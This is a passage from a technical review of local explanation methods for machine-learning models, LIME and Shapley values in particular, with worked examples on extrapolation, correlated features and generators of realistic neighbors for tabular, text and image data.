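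How badly a model extrapolates depends on its type. A forest averages training outcomes, so it can't return a value outside their range. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, neural networks' predictions in the empty corners varied widely from one training run to the next. A regression with products of features can do much worse. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, trained such a regression on Boston house prices, which average about 22.5. When they used SHAP, another popular explainer, on a house with a predicted price of 6.0, the regression predicted −1,000 for one of SHAP's queries, and SHAP attributed 448 to the property-tax feature.

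Borgonovo and colleagues found that extrapolation had little overall effect on a neural network and a random forest trained on the same housing data. The network still showed some effect, with the importance of highway access about 300% higher when they shuffled that feature freely than when they restricted the shuffling to realistic values. Extrapolation doesn't explain the whole gap, because restricted shuffling makes smaller changes, which would lower the importance even in a model that extrapolates perfectly.

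Hooker and Mentch make an exception for LIME, which they say does not suffer from extrapolation because it examines the model close to real data. This is true of a narrow neighborhood, as the noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 showed, but not of LIME's default neighborhood for tabular data, which is nearly global.

In *MeLIME*, Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues (2020) attribute a wrong explanation from LIME to unrealistic samples. They trained a neural network to predict the length of a spiral from the coordinates of a point on it, and the network reached an $R^2$ of 0.999. At the point (0, 8) the spiral runs almost horizontally, so they expected the horizontal coordinate to matter most, but LIME ranked the vertical coordinate first. When they drew samples only from near the spiral, the horizontal coordinate came first.

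LIME's explanation may describe the network correctly even though it is wrong about the spiral. If the spiral starts at its center, its previous turn crosses the vertical axis at about 1.6, where the length is about 2, compared with about 32 at the instance. The network's output must therefore rise by almost 5 per unit, on average, along a straight vertical path between the two turns, while along the spiral it changes by only about 1 per unit of horizontal movement. The network does respond more strongly to the vertical coordinate, but mostly at points where no data exist.

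A model can behave differently on unrealistic queries than on real cases, as *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) also observes. An explanation that relies on such queries can therefore misdescribe how the model treats real cases.

### Credit for features the model never reads

The case against realistic samples comes mainly from a debate about Shapley values. This method, which SHAP implements, divides a prediction among the features by revealing them one at a time, recording how the expected output changes, and averaging over every possible order. It fills in the features that are still hidden with sampled values. These can come from each feature's overall distribution, ignoring the revealed features (marginal or interventional sampling), or from the values that usually accompany the revealed ones (conditional or observational sampling). Analysts who fit local surrogates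 face the same choice.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for marginal sampling with a two-feature example. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, and in the data the features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The model ignores $x_2$, but learning that $x_2=1$ reveals that $x_1=1$. When both features are 1, conditional sampling therefore gives each feature a Shapley value of 1/4, while marginal sampling gives $x_2$ a value of zero.

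Their broader argument is causal. A person's real income may be tied to many other facts about that person, but an analyst can change the income entered into the model and leave every other input alone. Because the inputs cause the output, the way to find out what one input does is to set it and observe the output, without letting the other inputs shift to match. On this view, querying the model with unrealistic inputs is a legitimate experiment.

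If two columns are always equal in the real data and in every sample, a local linear surrogate fits equally well whether it puts the whole coefficient on one column or splits it between them in any way. Finding out which column the model uses therefore requires an unrealistic sample in which the columns differ, and one such sample can be enough.

With a correlation of 0.9 instead of 1, the result depends on the penalty in the fit. Let $f=x_1$ again, standardize both features, and fit a ridge regression that minimizes the average squared error plus $0.1(\beta_1^2+\beta_2^2)$. If $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances of the samples, the coefficients are

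$$\beta = (\Sigma + 0.1\,I)^{-1}\,\Sigma\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Independent samples have $\Sigma=I$, which gives (0.91, 0). The penalty shrinks the first coefficient a little and leaves the second at exactly zero. For realistic samples, the calculation is

$$\beta = \begin{pmatrix}1.1 & 0.9\\0.9 & 1.1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.9\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0.73\\0.23\end{pmatrix}.$$

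Almost a quarter of the credit now goes to a feature that the model doesn't use. The penalty grows with the square of each coefficient, so two moderate coefficients add less to it than one large one. Since the features are near duplicates, splitting the coefficient between them hardly worsens the fit.

LIME's default penalty is much weaker. It is 1 in total, regardless of the number of samples, so with 5,000 equally weighted samples it is 0.0002 on the scale used here. The realistic coefficients are then (0.999, 0.001), and the false credit is negligible. But if the sample weights sum to 10, LIME's default is as strong as the penalty in the example.

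Removing the penalty does not always solve the problem. Suppose the black box returns $x_1^2$, where $x_1$ follows a standard normal distribution, and ignores a second feature, $x_2$, that always equals $x_1^2$. A linear surrogate fitted to realistic samples has coefficients (0, 1) and an $R^2$ of 1, but it attributes the output entirely to the feature that the black box ignores.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same kind of false credit in health records. They trained a linear model on data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Conditional Shapley values gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input to the model, because it correlates with features that were.

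Janzing and colleagues also ran simulations, some with linear models and others with smartphone motion data, in which marginal Shapley values came closer to the correct answer than conditional ones. However, they defined the correct answer for each feature as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which for a linear model is exactly the marginal Shapley value. Someone who preferred conditional values would not accept this definition, so the experiments add little to the argument, which is good enough without them.

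Their argument also doesn't defend LIME's default sampler. When they set one input, they draw the others from their joint distribution, which preserves the links among those features, whereas LIME breaks the links among all features. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) compares both approaches for Shapley values and notes that treating every feature as independent makes the off-manifold problem worse. Analysts in its study still rated that version the clearest, which may make it popular but isn't evidence that it is more accurate.

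### What realistic samples cost

Realistic samples make coefficients less precise, even with no penalty. When two features nearly always move together, few samples show what happens when only one of them changes. For a correlation $\rho$, the variance of each coefficient grows by the factor

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

which is 5.3 at 0.9. A perfectly linear black box isn't affected, because its outputs determine the coefficients exactly. If the black box has small bumps with a standard deviation of 0.5, though, 100 independent samples give each coefficient a standard error of 0.05, and 100 realistic samples give 0.11. The errors also tend to offset each other, so when one coefficient comes out too high, the other usually comes out too low. The analyst needs about five times as many queries to get the same precision.

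Generating realistic samples takes extra work. One approach is to keep the independent draws and give the unrealistic ones less weight. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) adds a LIME-compatible module that scores how close each perturbation is to the original data.

Like a narrow kernel, such weights greatly reduce the effective sample size. Reweighting independent draws to match the pair with a correlation of 0.9 reduces 5,000 samples to an effective 950. With five such pairs, the effective sample size falls to about one. Reweighting can restore one or two correlations lost by independent sampling, but a table with many needs a generator that produces realistic rows directly.

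Either way, the analyst needs a model of the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists this as a drawback of staying on the manifold, because someone must also check the extra model. *RelShap* (2026) describes a compromise for Shapley values that sets inputs freely but discards combinations that a classifier labels off-manifold. The explanation then depends on how good the classifier is. A flawed generator can be worse than independent sampling because its mistakes are harder to see. Independent draws are known to ignore correlations, but few readers will know which correlations a neural generator has missed.

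### Choosing by purpose

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether an explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". They illustrate the first with a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. Using records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value, and set the top features to their averages one at a time. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This was almost inevitable, because for a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average. The example still describes what an applicant wants well, as long as the applicant can change one feature without affecting the others.

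That condition often fails. An applicant who pays off debt may keep the same income, but one who takes a second job changes both income and working hours. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) handles correlated features according to why they are correlated. If two features are correlated only because of a hidden common cause, changing one leaves the other alone, and the result is the same as with marginal sampling. If one feature affects the other, changing the first should also change the second. For advice on what to change, the best samples therefore vary what the applicant can control, update the features this affects, and hold everything else fixed. This requires knowing which features affect which, and correlations alone don't show that.

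An auditor who asks whether a model uses a particular column should sample that column independently of the others. A column the model ignores then has no effect on its output, however strongly it correlates with other columns in the real data. Realistic samples are suited to checking whether the model's decisions follow a sensitive trait that it does not take as an input. Chen and colleagues point out that the credit given to unused features is useful here because it can reveal that other columns act as stand-ins for the trait. They add that simpler methods, such as checking the correlations directly, can also find these stand-ins.

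Realistic samples are better for someone who wants to know how the model treats similar cases, such as a doctor deciding whether to rely on a prediction for a patient. The model's response to impossible patients is irrelevant to that decision. When features are correlated, the doctor should read their coefficients as a group. In the ridge example, the split between 0.73 and 0.23 is misleading, but the total of 0.95 correctly describes what happens when both features rise together.

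The choice is less clear when the aim is to learn about the world. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones did. But switching to a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes also improved the results with marginal values. Training that model took seconds, while calculating the conditional values took six hours. A scientist with this aim may do better to change the model than the samples.

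If the deployed model will receive unusual inputs, an explanation should also cover its behavior off the data manifold. A fraud detector, for instance, may receive combinations of features that no honest customer produces. Restricting the samples to past data would hide how the model responds to those cases.

When the purpose doesn't settle the choice, the analyst can run both versions and compare them. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) does this with a related explainer, using marginal sampling by default and a simple conditional sampler as a check. The conditional sampler draws from the training records closest to the instance in the two features that correlate most with the one under study. If both versions give the same ranking, the choice doesn't matter for that prediction. If they differ, the analyst should report both and state which question each one answers.

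Narrowing the neighborhood often removes the disagreement between realistic and independent samples. The kernel gives little weight to samples far out along the diagonal, which weakens the correlation in the weighted data. With LIME's default width for two columns, the correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.77. It is 0.29 at a width of 0.3 and 0.05 at a width of 0.1, so realistic and independent samples become almost interchangeable. If the model is smooth and the question is about small changes, the analyst can use independent noise instead of a generator of realistic samples.

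## Generating realistic neighbors for tabular data

When features are correlated, the samples in a wide neighborhood need to keep those correlations. The simplest methods reuse real records, which are realistic by definition. But few real records lie near any one instance, so other methods learn patterns from the data and generate new records. Methods that learn more can produce more neighbors, but their errors are harder to spot.

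### Reusing real rows

Zafar and Khan (2019), in *DLIME*, replace LIME's random samples with part of the training data.

1. DLIME groups the training rows by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until one remains. It then cuts the resulting tree at the widest gap between successive merges.
2. For a new instance, it finds the nearest training row.
3. It takes every row in that row's cluster and queries the black box at these rows.
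4. It fits a linear regression to the results.

None of these steps is random, so repeated runs agree. Zafar and Khan ran DLIME and LIME ten times each on one test instance from each of three medical datasets and measured the Jaccard distance between runs, which is one minus the Jaccard index. The distance was 0 for DLIME. For LIME, it was 9% to 18% with random forests and 39% to 58% with neural networks.

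A method that gave every patient the same explanation would also score 0, and DLIME comes close to that. On all three datasets the tree split into just two clusters, so each patient's neighborhood is one of two large parts of the training data. Unless the regression weights the rows by distance, DLIME can return only two different explanations per dataset. The pseudocode does pass distances to the regression, and Knab and colleagues interpret them as weights, but the paper names no kernel. The clusters can also be too small for the regression. The hepatitis data have 80 complete records, 64 of them for training, so the smaller cluster has at most 32 rows for about 20 features.

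Shankaranarayana and Runje (2019) object to training rows for another reason in *ALIME*. A black box that has memorized its training data may treat those rows differently from new ones, and the surrogate would then describe the memorized answers. This is a fair concern about overfitted models, but the analyst can avoid the problem by using rows held out of training.

Using only the nearest rows instead of a whole cluster makes the neighborhood more local, but can leave too few rows when there are many features. Among 10,000 rows with two independent standardized features, about 3,900 lie within one standard deviation of an average instance. With ten such features, only about two rows do. Correlation between features lessens the problem, because ten features driven by two underlying factors behave more like two features than ten.

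A kernel can make better use of such rows than a hard cutoff. Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, apply this idea to Shapley values. Their method, Neighbourhood SHAP, fills in the hidden features from real rows $x^{(i)}$ and estimates the expected output as

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, f\bigl(x_S,\,x^{(i)}_{\bar S}\bigr)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D\bigl(x_{\bar S},\,x^{(i)}_{\bar S}\bigr)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

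where $S$ is the set of revealed features and $\bar S$ the hidden ones. Each query mixes values from the instance and from a real row, so it isn't a real row itself. When the two are close together, though, the mixture is usually realistic. On four datasets, classifiers were much worse at telling these queries from real rows when the kernel was narrow.

In a bicycle-rental example, using a local neighborhood reverses the sign of temperature's attribution. On a day with a normalized temperature of 0.82, far above the median of 0.50, ordinary Shapley values attribute an increase in rentals to the heat, while Neighbourhood SHAP with a narrow kernel attributes a decrease. The raw data show the same reversal, with a correlation between temperature and rentals of +0.47 overall but −0.08 among days within 0.05 of this temperature. The second correlation is weak, so the sign is more trustworthy than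 the size.

As with LIME's kernel, changing the width requires no new queries. But in sparse regions, a few rows carry most of the weight and the estimates become erratic. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest adapting the width to the instance, for example so that the closest quarter of the rows gets no more than three quarters of the weight. This protects against erratic estimates, but it also leaves at least a quarter of the weight on the most distant three quarters of the rows, so the neighborhood is hardly local.

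### Borrowing rows from a related dataset

An analyst with too few rows may be able to use rows from another dataset. *ITL-LIME* (Raza, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains a model trained on a small target dataset by drawing on a larger source dataset that has the same features and labels.

1. ITL-LIME divides the source data into clusters, each represented by a real row at its center.
2. It finds the center closest to the instance, among those with the same label, and takes rows from that cluster.
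3. It adds the instance's nearest neighbors from the target data.
4. It trains an encoder, a network that turns each row into a list of numbers, on the combined rows. The training scrambles some of a row's features and rewards the encoder for placing the original and scrambled versions close together.
5. It weights each row by its distance from the instance in the encoder's output, queries the target model at all the rows and fits a linear surrogate.

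In one test, the source data were 96,738 diabetes records from the mainland United States, and the targets were 763 records from the Virgin Islands and 523 from Guam. Another test used data on students from different parts of India. Raza and colleagues explained 40 instances per target and scored the surrogates by AUC, which measures how well a surrogate separates the black box's two predicted classes (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

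| Target data and black box | LIME | DLIME | ITL-LIME without source rows | ITL-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guam, support vector machine | 0.805 | 0.860 | 0.846 | 0.912 |
| Guam, neural network | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.844 | 0.907 |
| East India, support vector machine | 0.750 | 0.857 | 0.842 | 0.889 |
| East India, neural network | 0.761 | 0.856 | 0.845 | 0.918 |

Without the source rows, ITL-LIME does slightly worse than DLIME. With the source rows but LIME's usual weighting, it scores between 0.845 and 0.862, about the same as DLIME. The improvement therefore depends on both the source rows and the encoder.

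The method's performance also depends on the number of clusters. For the neural network on the East India data, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) is 0.896 with 15 clusters, 0.818 with 11 and 0.747 with 25. DLIME scores 0.821 on the same task and LIME 0.751, so a poor choice can remove the whole advantage. Raza and colleagues chose 15 from the source data alone, which is reassuring, but they set the ratio of source rows to target rows by trial. They recommend at least one target row for every two source rows, but it is unclear how they reach that ratio, because an average cluster of the mainland data holds about 6,400 rows, eight times as many as the entire Virgin Islands dataset.

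Borrowed rows must also be realistic for the target population. If mainland patients have combinations of age and weight that are rare among islanders, the surrogate will partly describe how the model treats mainlanders.

### Sampling from an estimated density

A kernel density estimate turns a set of real rows into a smooth distribution by placing a small bell curve on each one. MeLIME, which Botari and colleagues tested on the spiral, uses this to make new rows near old ones. It picks a random training row $\tilde x$ within a radius $r$ of the instance and adds Gaussian noise to it:

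$$x_{\text{new}} = \tilde x + h\,\varepsilon .$$

The bandwidth $h$ is the spread of each small bell curve, and $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. The surrogate then gives all the new rows equal weight.

The samples follow the data's density, so near the edge of the data they are not centered on the instance. Suppose one feature has a standard normal distribution, the instance is at 2 and the radius is 1. The real rows between 1 and 3 average 1.5. A line fitted to the parabola $x^2$ on those rows has a slope of about 3.5, while the gradient at the instance is 4. If no row lies within the radius, the sampler has no rows to start from.

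With many features, the noise itself becomes unrealistic. A standard rule sets the bandwidth for $n$ rows and $p$ features, in standard deviations, at

$$b = \left(\frac{4}{n(p+2)}\right)^{1/(p+4)} .$$

For 1,000 rows of standardized data, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32 with two features, 0.56 with ten and 0.77 with thirty. If two features in a ten-column table have a correlation of 0.9, adding this noise independently to each raises the standard deviation of their difference from 0.45 to 0.92, so the generated rows follow the correlation much less closely than real ones do.

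*SurvLIMEpy* (Pachón-García, Hernández-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) uses the same bandwidth rule in a package that explains predictions of how long something will take to happen, such as a patient's survival time. The package centers one of the small bell curves on the instance and samples from that, rather than from the full density estimate. The samples are therefore independent noise, as in s-LIME, and ignore correlations. The package then weights each sample by the same bell curve, which shrinks the effective neighborhood to a spread of $b/\sqrt2$, or 0.40 standard deviations with 1,000 rows and ten features.

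The rule gives a default width that narrows as data accumulate, but it was designed for estimating densities and doesn't depend on the black box. In the package's simulations, the black box and the surrogate are both Cox models, which are standard survival models with one coefficient per feature. Almost any set of samples would recover the right coefficients, so the simulations don't show whether the neighborhood is a good one.

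A Gaussian mixture keeps correlations better. It describes the data as a weighted sum of larger bell curves, each with its own center and correlations. Knab and colleagues list GMM-LIME as a variant that samples from such a mixture. Mixtures are also convenient for local sampling because multiplying one by a Gaussian kernel gives another mixture. A component with center $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ becomes a bell curve with covariance and center

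$$C = \left(\Sigma^{-1} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2} I\right)^{-1}, \qquad m = C\left(\Sigma^{-1}\mu + \frac{x}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

and the components closest to the instance gain a larger share. The analyst can then draw every sample from the effective neighborhood and weight them equally.

If two features have means of zero and a correlation of 0.9, an instance at (1, 0.5) and a kernel width of 0.5 give samples with a correlation of 0.51, centered on (0.73, 0.59). The center moves away from the instance because the instance has a slightly unusual combination of values and more typical ones are nearby. An analyst who wants the samples centered on the instance can keep $C$ and replace $m$ with $x$. Sampling this way takes little more computation than adding independent noise and keeps the local correlation, though a mixture with a few components will miss sharply curved relationships.

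### Perturbing along fewer directions

MeLIME has a second sampler for tables with many features. It estimates the density along only the first few principal components, samples new points from it, and converts them back into full rows. This makes density estimation easier, but the discarded directions no longer vary. With one component for the pair above, every generated row has equal values for the two features. No generated row exactly matches an instance at (1, 0.6), and the surrogate can't show which of the two features the black box uses.

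Botari and colleagues applied this sampler to a random forest that classifies iris flowers. For one flower, MeLIME's surrogate gave the most weight to petal length and width, which separate the two likely species in the data. LIME's explanation was similar, but its surrogate differed from the forest's output by about 0.12, while MeLIME's differed by at most 0.04.

Principal components of the whole table can give poor directions for perturbation when the data follow a curve. The spiral as a whole needs two dimensions, but near the point (0, 8) it is almost a horizontal line. An analyst can instead compute the components from the nearest real rows and perturb the instance only along those. A step of 0.5 along the local line lands less than 0.02 from the spiral, while a step of 3 lands almost 0.6 away. Local components therefore suit small neighborhoods, provided there are enough nearby rows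 to estimate the directions.

### The rest of MeLIME

MeLIME adds samples in batches, refits the surrogate after each batch, and stops when both the coefficients and the fitting error have nearly stopped changing. This saves queries but makes the result look more certain than it is, because successive fits share most of their samples and would agree closely even if both were wrong. For a simple average, the typical change after $k$ batches is only $1/\sqrt{k}$ times the remaining random error, or a tenth of it after 100 batches. Comparing two independent runs is a safer test.

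MeLIME's surrogate can be a linear formula, a small tree or a set of summary statistics, such as the average output when one feature changes. MeLIME also shows the five samples that most favor the prediction and the five that most oppose it.

For text, MeLIME replaces a random word with one that has a similar word2vec embedding, a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word appears. In an example from Botari and colleagues, a classifier gave a review calling a film "surprisingly refreshing" a 0.71 probability of being positive. Replacing "refreshing" with "dull" lowered this to 0.47, and replacing "the masses" with "wonderful masses" raised it to 0.82. Words with opposite meanings, such as "refreshing" and "dull", can have similar embeddings, which is useful here because swapping them changes the prediction. The phrase "wonderful masses" isn't sensible English, but the higher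 probability shows that the classifier reacts to single words.

MeLIME uses a variational autoencoder to generate neighbors for images of handwritten digits. Botari and colleagues judged the resulting explanations by eye and did not test this sampler on tabular data.

### ALIME's encoder weights samples but doesn't create them

An autoencoder is a neural network made of an encoder, which compresses a row into a few numbers called its latent code, and a decoder, which rebuilds the row from that code. ALIME, short for autoencoder-based LIME, does not generate samples this way, although its name suggests that it does.

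1. ALIME trains a denoising autoencoder, which receives real rows with a little noise added and learns to return the clean versions.
2. It draws a large set of samples from an ordinary Gaussian, once for all the instances.
3. It encodes the samples and the instance, and measures the distances $d$ between their codes.
4. It keeps the closest samples and gives each the weight $e^{-d}$.
5. It fits a linear surrogate to the original Gaussian samples.

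The decoder isn't used after training. The samples ignore correlations, as LIME's do, and the autoencoder changes only which samples count and how much. Ranjbar and Safabakhsh (2022), in *Using Decision Tree as Local Interpretable Model in Autoencoder-based LIME*, describe ALIME the same way. They reimplemented it because its code wasn't public.

Weighting samples by the distance between codes can give unrealistic samples a high weight. Suppose the encoder compresses each row of the pair of features with a correlation of 0.9 to the single number $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$. The instance (1.5, 1.5) and the sample (3, 0) then have the same code. The distance between their codes is zero, so the sample gets the full weight of 1, even though its combination of values almost never occurs. Denoising encourages this because it trains the network to remove small departures from the data as noise.

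The decoder would rebuild (3, 0) as (1.5, 1.5), a reconstruction error of 2.1, which shows that the sample is unrealistic. An analyst who uses latent distances should discard samples with large reconstruction errors.

ALIME still produces better surrogates than LIME in most tests. Shankaranarayana and Runje report a closer fit and more stable coefficients in their own experiments on three medical datasets. Raza and colleagues also found a higher AUC for ALIME in all eight combinations of dataset and black box. But ALIME also discards distant samples, while LIME by default covers nearly the whole table. Neither study tests a version of LIME that keeps the same number of samples, chosen by ordinary distance, so the gain may have little to do with the autoencoder.

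Ranjbar and Safabakhsh's results are less encouraging for large tables. They checked how often the surrogate's predicted class at the instance matched the black box's. The linear surrogate's best scores were 100% on the hepatitis data, 95% on the liver data, and 79% on 1,000 people from the Adult census data. About three quarters of the people in the Adult dataset belong to the lower income class, so a surrogate that always predicted that class might do nearly as well. The best score for a decision tree surrogate was no higher on any dataset.

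### Decoding new rows

A variational autoencoder can generate rows because its training pushes the latent codes to follow a standard normal distribution, so a new code from the same region should decode to a plausible row. MeLIME's version encodes the instance, adds a random number between $-r$ and $r$ to each component of the code, and decodes the result.

Suppose a bank has salaried customers who earn about 40 thousand dollars, with credit limits near 10 thousand, and company owners who earn about 90 thousand, with limits near 40 thousand. Few customers fall in between. A variational autoencoder with a single latent number $z$ might learn the decoder

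$$\text{income} = 65 + 5z + 20\tanh(10z), \qquad \text{limit} = 24 + 2z + 14\tanh(10z).$$

The bell curve has no gap in the middle, so the two groups end up next to each other in latent space. An applicant with an income of about 45 thousand and a limit of 10 thousand has the code −0.2. Moving the code by 0.4 in each direction gives the following rows:

| Latent code | Income (thousand dollars) | Credit limit (thousand dollars) |
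|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 42 | 9 |
| −0.2 (the applicant) | 45 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 85 | 38 |

A step in one direction changes the income by less than 3 thousand dollars, while an equally long step in the other direction changes it by about 40 thousand. If the noise is uniform between −0.4 and 0.4, a quarter of the samples have a code above zero and an income above 65 thousand. The surrogate would then partly describe the difference between employees and company owners.

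For a small latent step $\varepsilon$, the squared distance in features is about

$$\varepsilon^\top J^\top J\,\varepsilon,$$

where $J$ contains the decoder's rates of change. Here, income changes by 205 thousand dollars per unit of $z$ at zero, but by only 5 thousand at −0.6. The same latent radius can therefore mean very different neighborhoods for two customers. The analyst should measure distances between the decoded rows and the instance, in standardized features, and apply the kernel to those.

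The decoder may also be unable to reproduce the instance. With one latent number, every decoded row lies on a single curve. An applicant who earns 45 thousand but has a limit of 25 thousand is not on that curve, and the closest row the decoder can produce has an income of about 52 thousand and a limit of 15 thousand. Adding noise to that row's code gives neighbors of a different applicant. To check, the analyst can encode and decode the instance without noise, then compare the decoded row and the black box's prediction for it with the originals. If they differ much, the samples are unsuitable for this instance, however realistic they look.

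### CTGAN-LIME

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to produce rows that a second network, the discriminator, can't distinguish from real ones. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (Saito, Chua and colleagues, 2020) builds its sampler on CTGAN, a GAN for tables that mix numbers and categories.

1. They train CTGAN on the data.
2. For each instance, they give the generator random noise together with the instance's categorical values.
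3. Optionally, they discard rows that the discriminator scores as unrealistic.
4. They query the black box at the remaining rows and fit a linear surrogate.

The generator receives only the instance's categorical values, not its numerical ones, so a 24-year-old and a 60-year-old with the same categories get samples from the same distribution. If the table has no categorical columns, all instances share one distribution. The analyst has to add a kernel over the numerical features to make the neighborhood local, which reduces the effective sample size.

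Conditioning on a categorical column such as sex can also prevent the surrogate from estimating its effect, because a generator that follows the condition exactly gives that column the same value in every sample. Saito and colleagues report attributions to categorical features, so the generator presumably doesn't always follow the condition. An analyst who wants to know the effect of a categorical column should leave it out of the condition.

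Saito and colleagues measure quality by turning the most influential features into a rule. The rule's precision is the share of samples satisfying it that the black box gives the same prediction as the instance.

| Dataset | LIME | CTGAN-LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Compas | 71.5% | 73.3% |
| German credit | 74.6% | 77.9% |
| Communities and crime | 82.9% | 80.6% |

These differences are small and don't all favor the same method, so realistic samples had no clear effect on the explanations, good or bad, by this measure. The measure doesn't test whether the coefficients are right, and a rule can have high precision just because the black box predicts one class for most people. However, CTGAN-LIME more reliably exposed biased models built to deceive explainers.

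Newer generators could keep samples closer to the instance. A diffusion model learns to produce realistic rows by removing noise in small steps, so an analyst could add a limited amount of noise to the instance and let the model remove it. The amount of noise would control the size of the neighborhood. A tabular foundation model, pretrained on many different tables, can predict one column from the others without training on the analyst's table. The analyst could use it to redraw one or two features of the instance while keeping the rest fixed. Both approaches would still need the checks on decoded rows described above, because a realistic row may still be far from the instance.

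### Following a causal graph

The methods so far learn which values occur together. Cinquini and Guidotti also try to learn which features influence which others. They note that a GAN may learn a dependency between features, but its samples may still violate it. Their method, CALIME, makes the dependencies explicit.

1. An algorithm infers a causal graph from the data, with arrows from causes to effects.
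2. For each feature without a cause in the graph, CALIME fits a distribution.
3. For each of the other features, it trains a regression that predicts the feature from its causes.
4. To make a sample, it randomly picks some of the features without causes and draws new values for them.
5. It uses the regressions to update every feature that depends on a changed one, and leaves the rest as they were.
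6. It weights the samples by distance and fits a sparse linear surrogate, as LIME does.

If age influences education, CALIME never changes education alone. When it changes age, it also predicts a new value for education. This is useful for asking what would happen to a real person, but it can't show how the black box uses education separately from age.

The updates can also erase what is unusual about the instance. Suppose debt depends on income and the regression predicts a debt of half the income. An applicant who earns $40,000 and owes $30,000 then owes $10,000 more than predicted. If a sample raises the income to $44,000, CALIME sets the debt to $22,000, so a small raise appears to lower the debt by $8,000. Adding the applicant's original $10,000 difference to the new prediction would give a more sensible debt of $32,000. CALIME also draws new incomes from the whole population, so only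 the kernel keeps the samples near the applicant.

The bigger risk is that the graph is wrong. The algorithm assumes that no hidden factor influences two of the features, that no features influence each other in a loop, and that the selection of records hasn't distorted the relationships. Bank data can easily violate all three assumptions, since the bank keeps full records only for the people it accepts. The experiments also used little data to infer the graph. For breast-cancer measurements, Cinquini and Guidotti had 141 records to infer the links among 30 features, or 435 pairs. The implementation accepts only continuous features, so it couldn't handle most loan tables without changes.

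An analyst who already knows some of the causal links can write them down instead of running the discovery step. A short list of statements such as "a second job raises both income and working hours" is easier for a colleague to check than a graph inferred from a few hundred rows.

### Sparse regions and missing data

All these methods are weakest for unusual instances, which are often the ones people ask about. A sampler that reuses rows finds few rows near such an instance, and a generator has learned the region from equally few. The generator can still produce 5,000 rows there, but they contain no more information about the data than those few real rows. Before using a generator, the analyst should count the real rows inside the intended neighborhood. If there are only a few, narrow independent noise around the instance is easier to defend than a large set of generated neighbors.

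Most of the methods also need individual records, which an applicant, a journalist or an outside auditor may not have. LIME takes training data too, but uses only summaries of each column. An analyst without the records can use a public dataset about similar people, with the same risk as ITL-LIME's borrowed rows. If the model's owner supplies a generator instead of the data, the analyst can't check it against real rows and has to trust the owner.

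The published comparisons don't identify a best method. Knab and colleagues found no available code for about half of the LIME variants they surveyed, and many papers compare a new variant only with the original LIME. Because LIME's default neighborhood for tables is wide, almost any more local sampler can beat it on local fidelity. A more informative baseline would be Gaussian noise centered on the instance, with the same spread as the realistic samples. This would separate the benefit of realism from the benefit of staying close to the instance.

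## Generating realistic neighbors for text and images

LIME perturbs a sentence by deleting words and a photograph by covering patches with a flat color. Neither result looks like the data the classifier learned from. In an example from *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), "The movie was bad" becomes "movie bad". Deleting words is still the usual way to apply LIME to text, according to *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026). Covering patches of a photograph leaves flat, hard-edged shapes that ordinary photographs don't contain.

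When the output changes, the classifier has lost a feature, but it has also received a strange input. Let $x_{\text{gap}}$ be the input with a hole in it and $x_{\text{fill}}$ the same input with something plausible in the hole. Then

$$f(x)-f(x_{\text{gap}}) = \bigl[f(x)-f(x_{\text{fill}})\bigr] + \bigl[f(x_{\text{fill}})-f(x_{\text{gap}})\bigr].$$

The first bracket is the effect of losing the feature, and the second is the reaction to the hole. LIME's coefficients mix the two.

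The second bracket can be large. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen slid a gray square across 1,000 photographs. Even when the square lay outside the object's bounding box, the class probability changed by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 when a generator filled the square with plausible content. In a photograph of a freight car, a gray square over part of the car lowered the probability from 0.832 to 0.391. In one of LIME's samples, where the car remained but the background was gray, the probability fell to 0.003.

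### One sentence, deleted and refilled

In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) imagine a classifier that labels all ungrammatical text negative. Suppose it gives "The movie was bad" a 0.9 probability of being negative. Replacing "bad" with a neutral adjective lowers the probability to 0.5, and replacing it with a word of praise lowers it to 0.1, but deleting any word leaves it at 0.9.

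| Words kept | After deletion | Output | After replacement | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | The movie was bad | 0.9 | The movie was bad | 0.9 |
| movie, bad | movie bad | 0.9 | That movie seemed bad | 0.9 |
| The, movie, was | The movie was | 0.9 | The movie was long | 0.5 |
| was | was | 0.9 | This film was long | 0.5 |

Keeping or dropping each of the four words gives 16 versions. A linear surrogate fitted with equal weights to all 16 versions made by deletion gives every word a coefficient of zero, including "bad". A surrogate fitted to the refilled versions gives "bad" a coefficient of 0.4 and the other words zero. Each surrogate matches the classifier perfectly on the samples it was fitted to.

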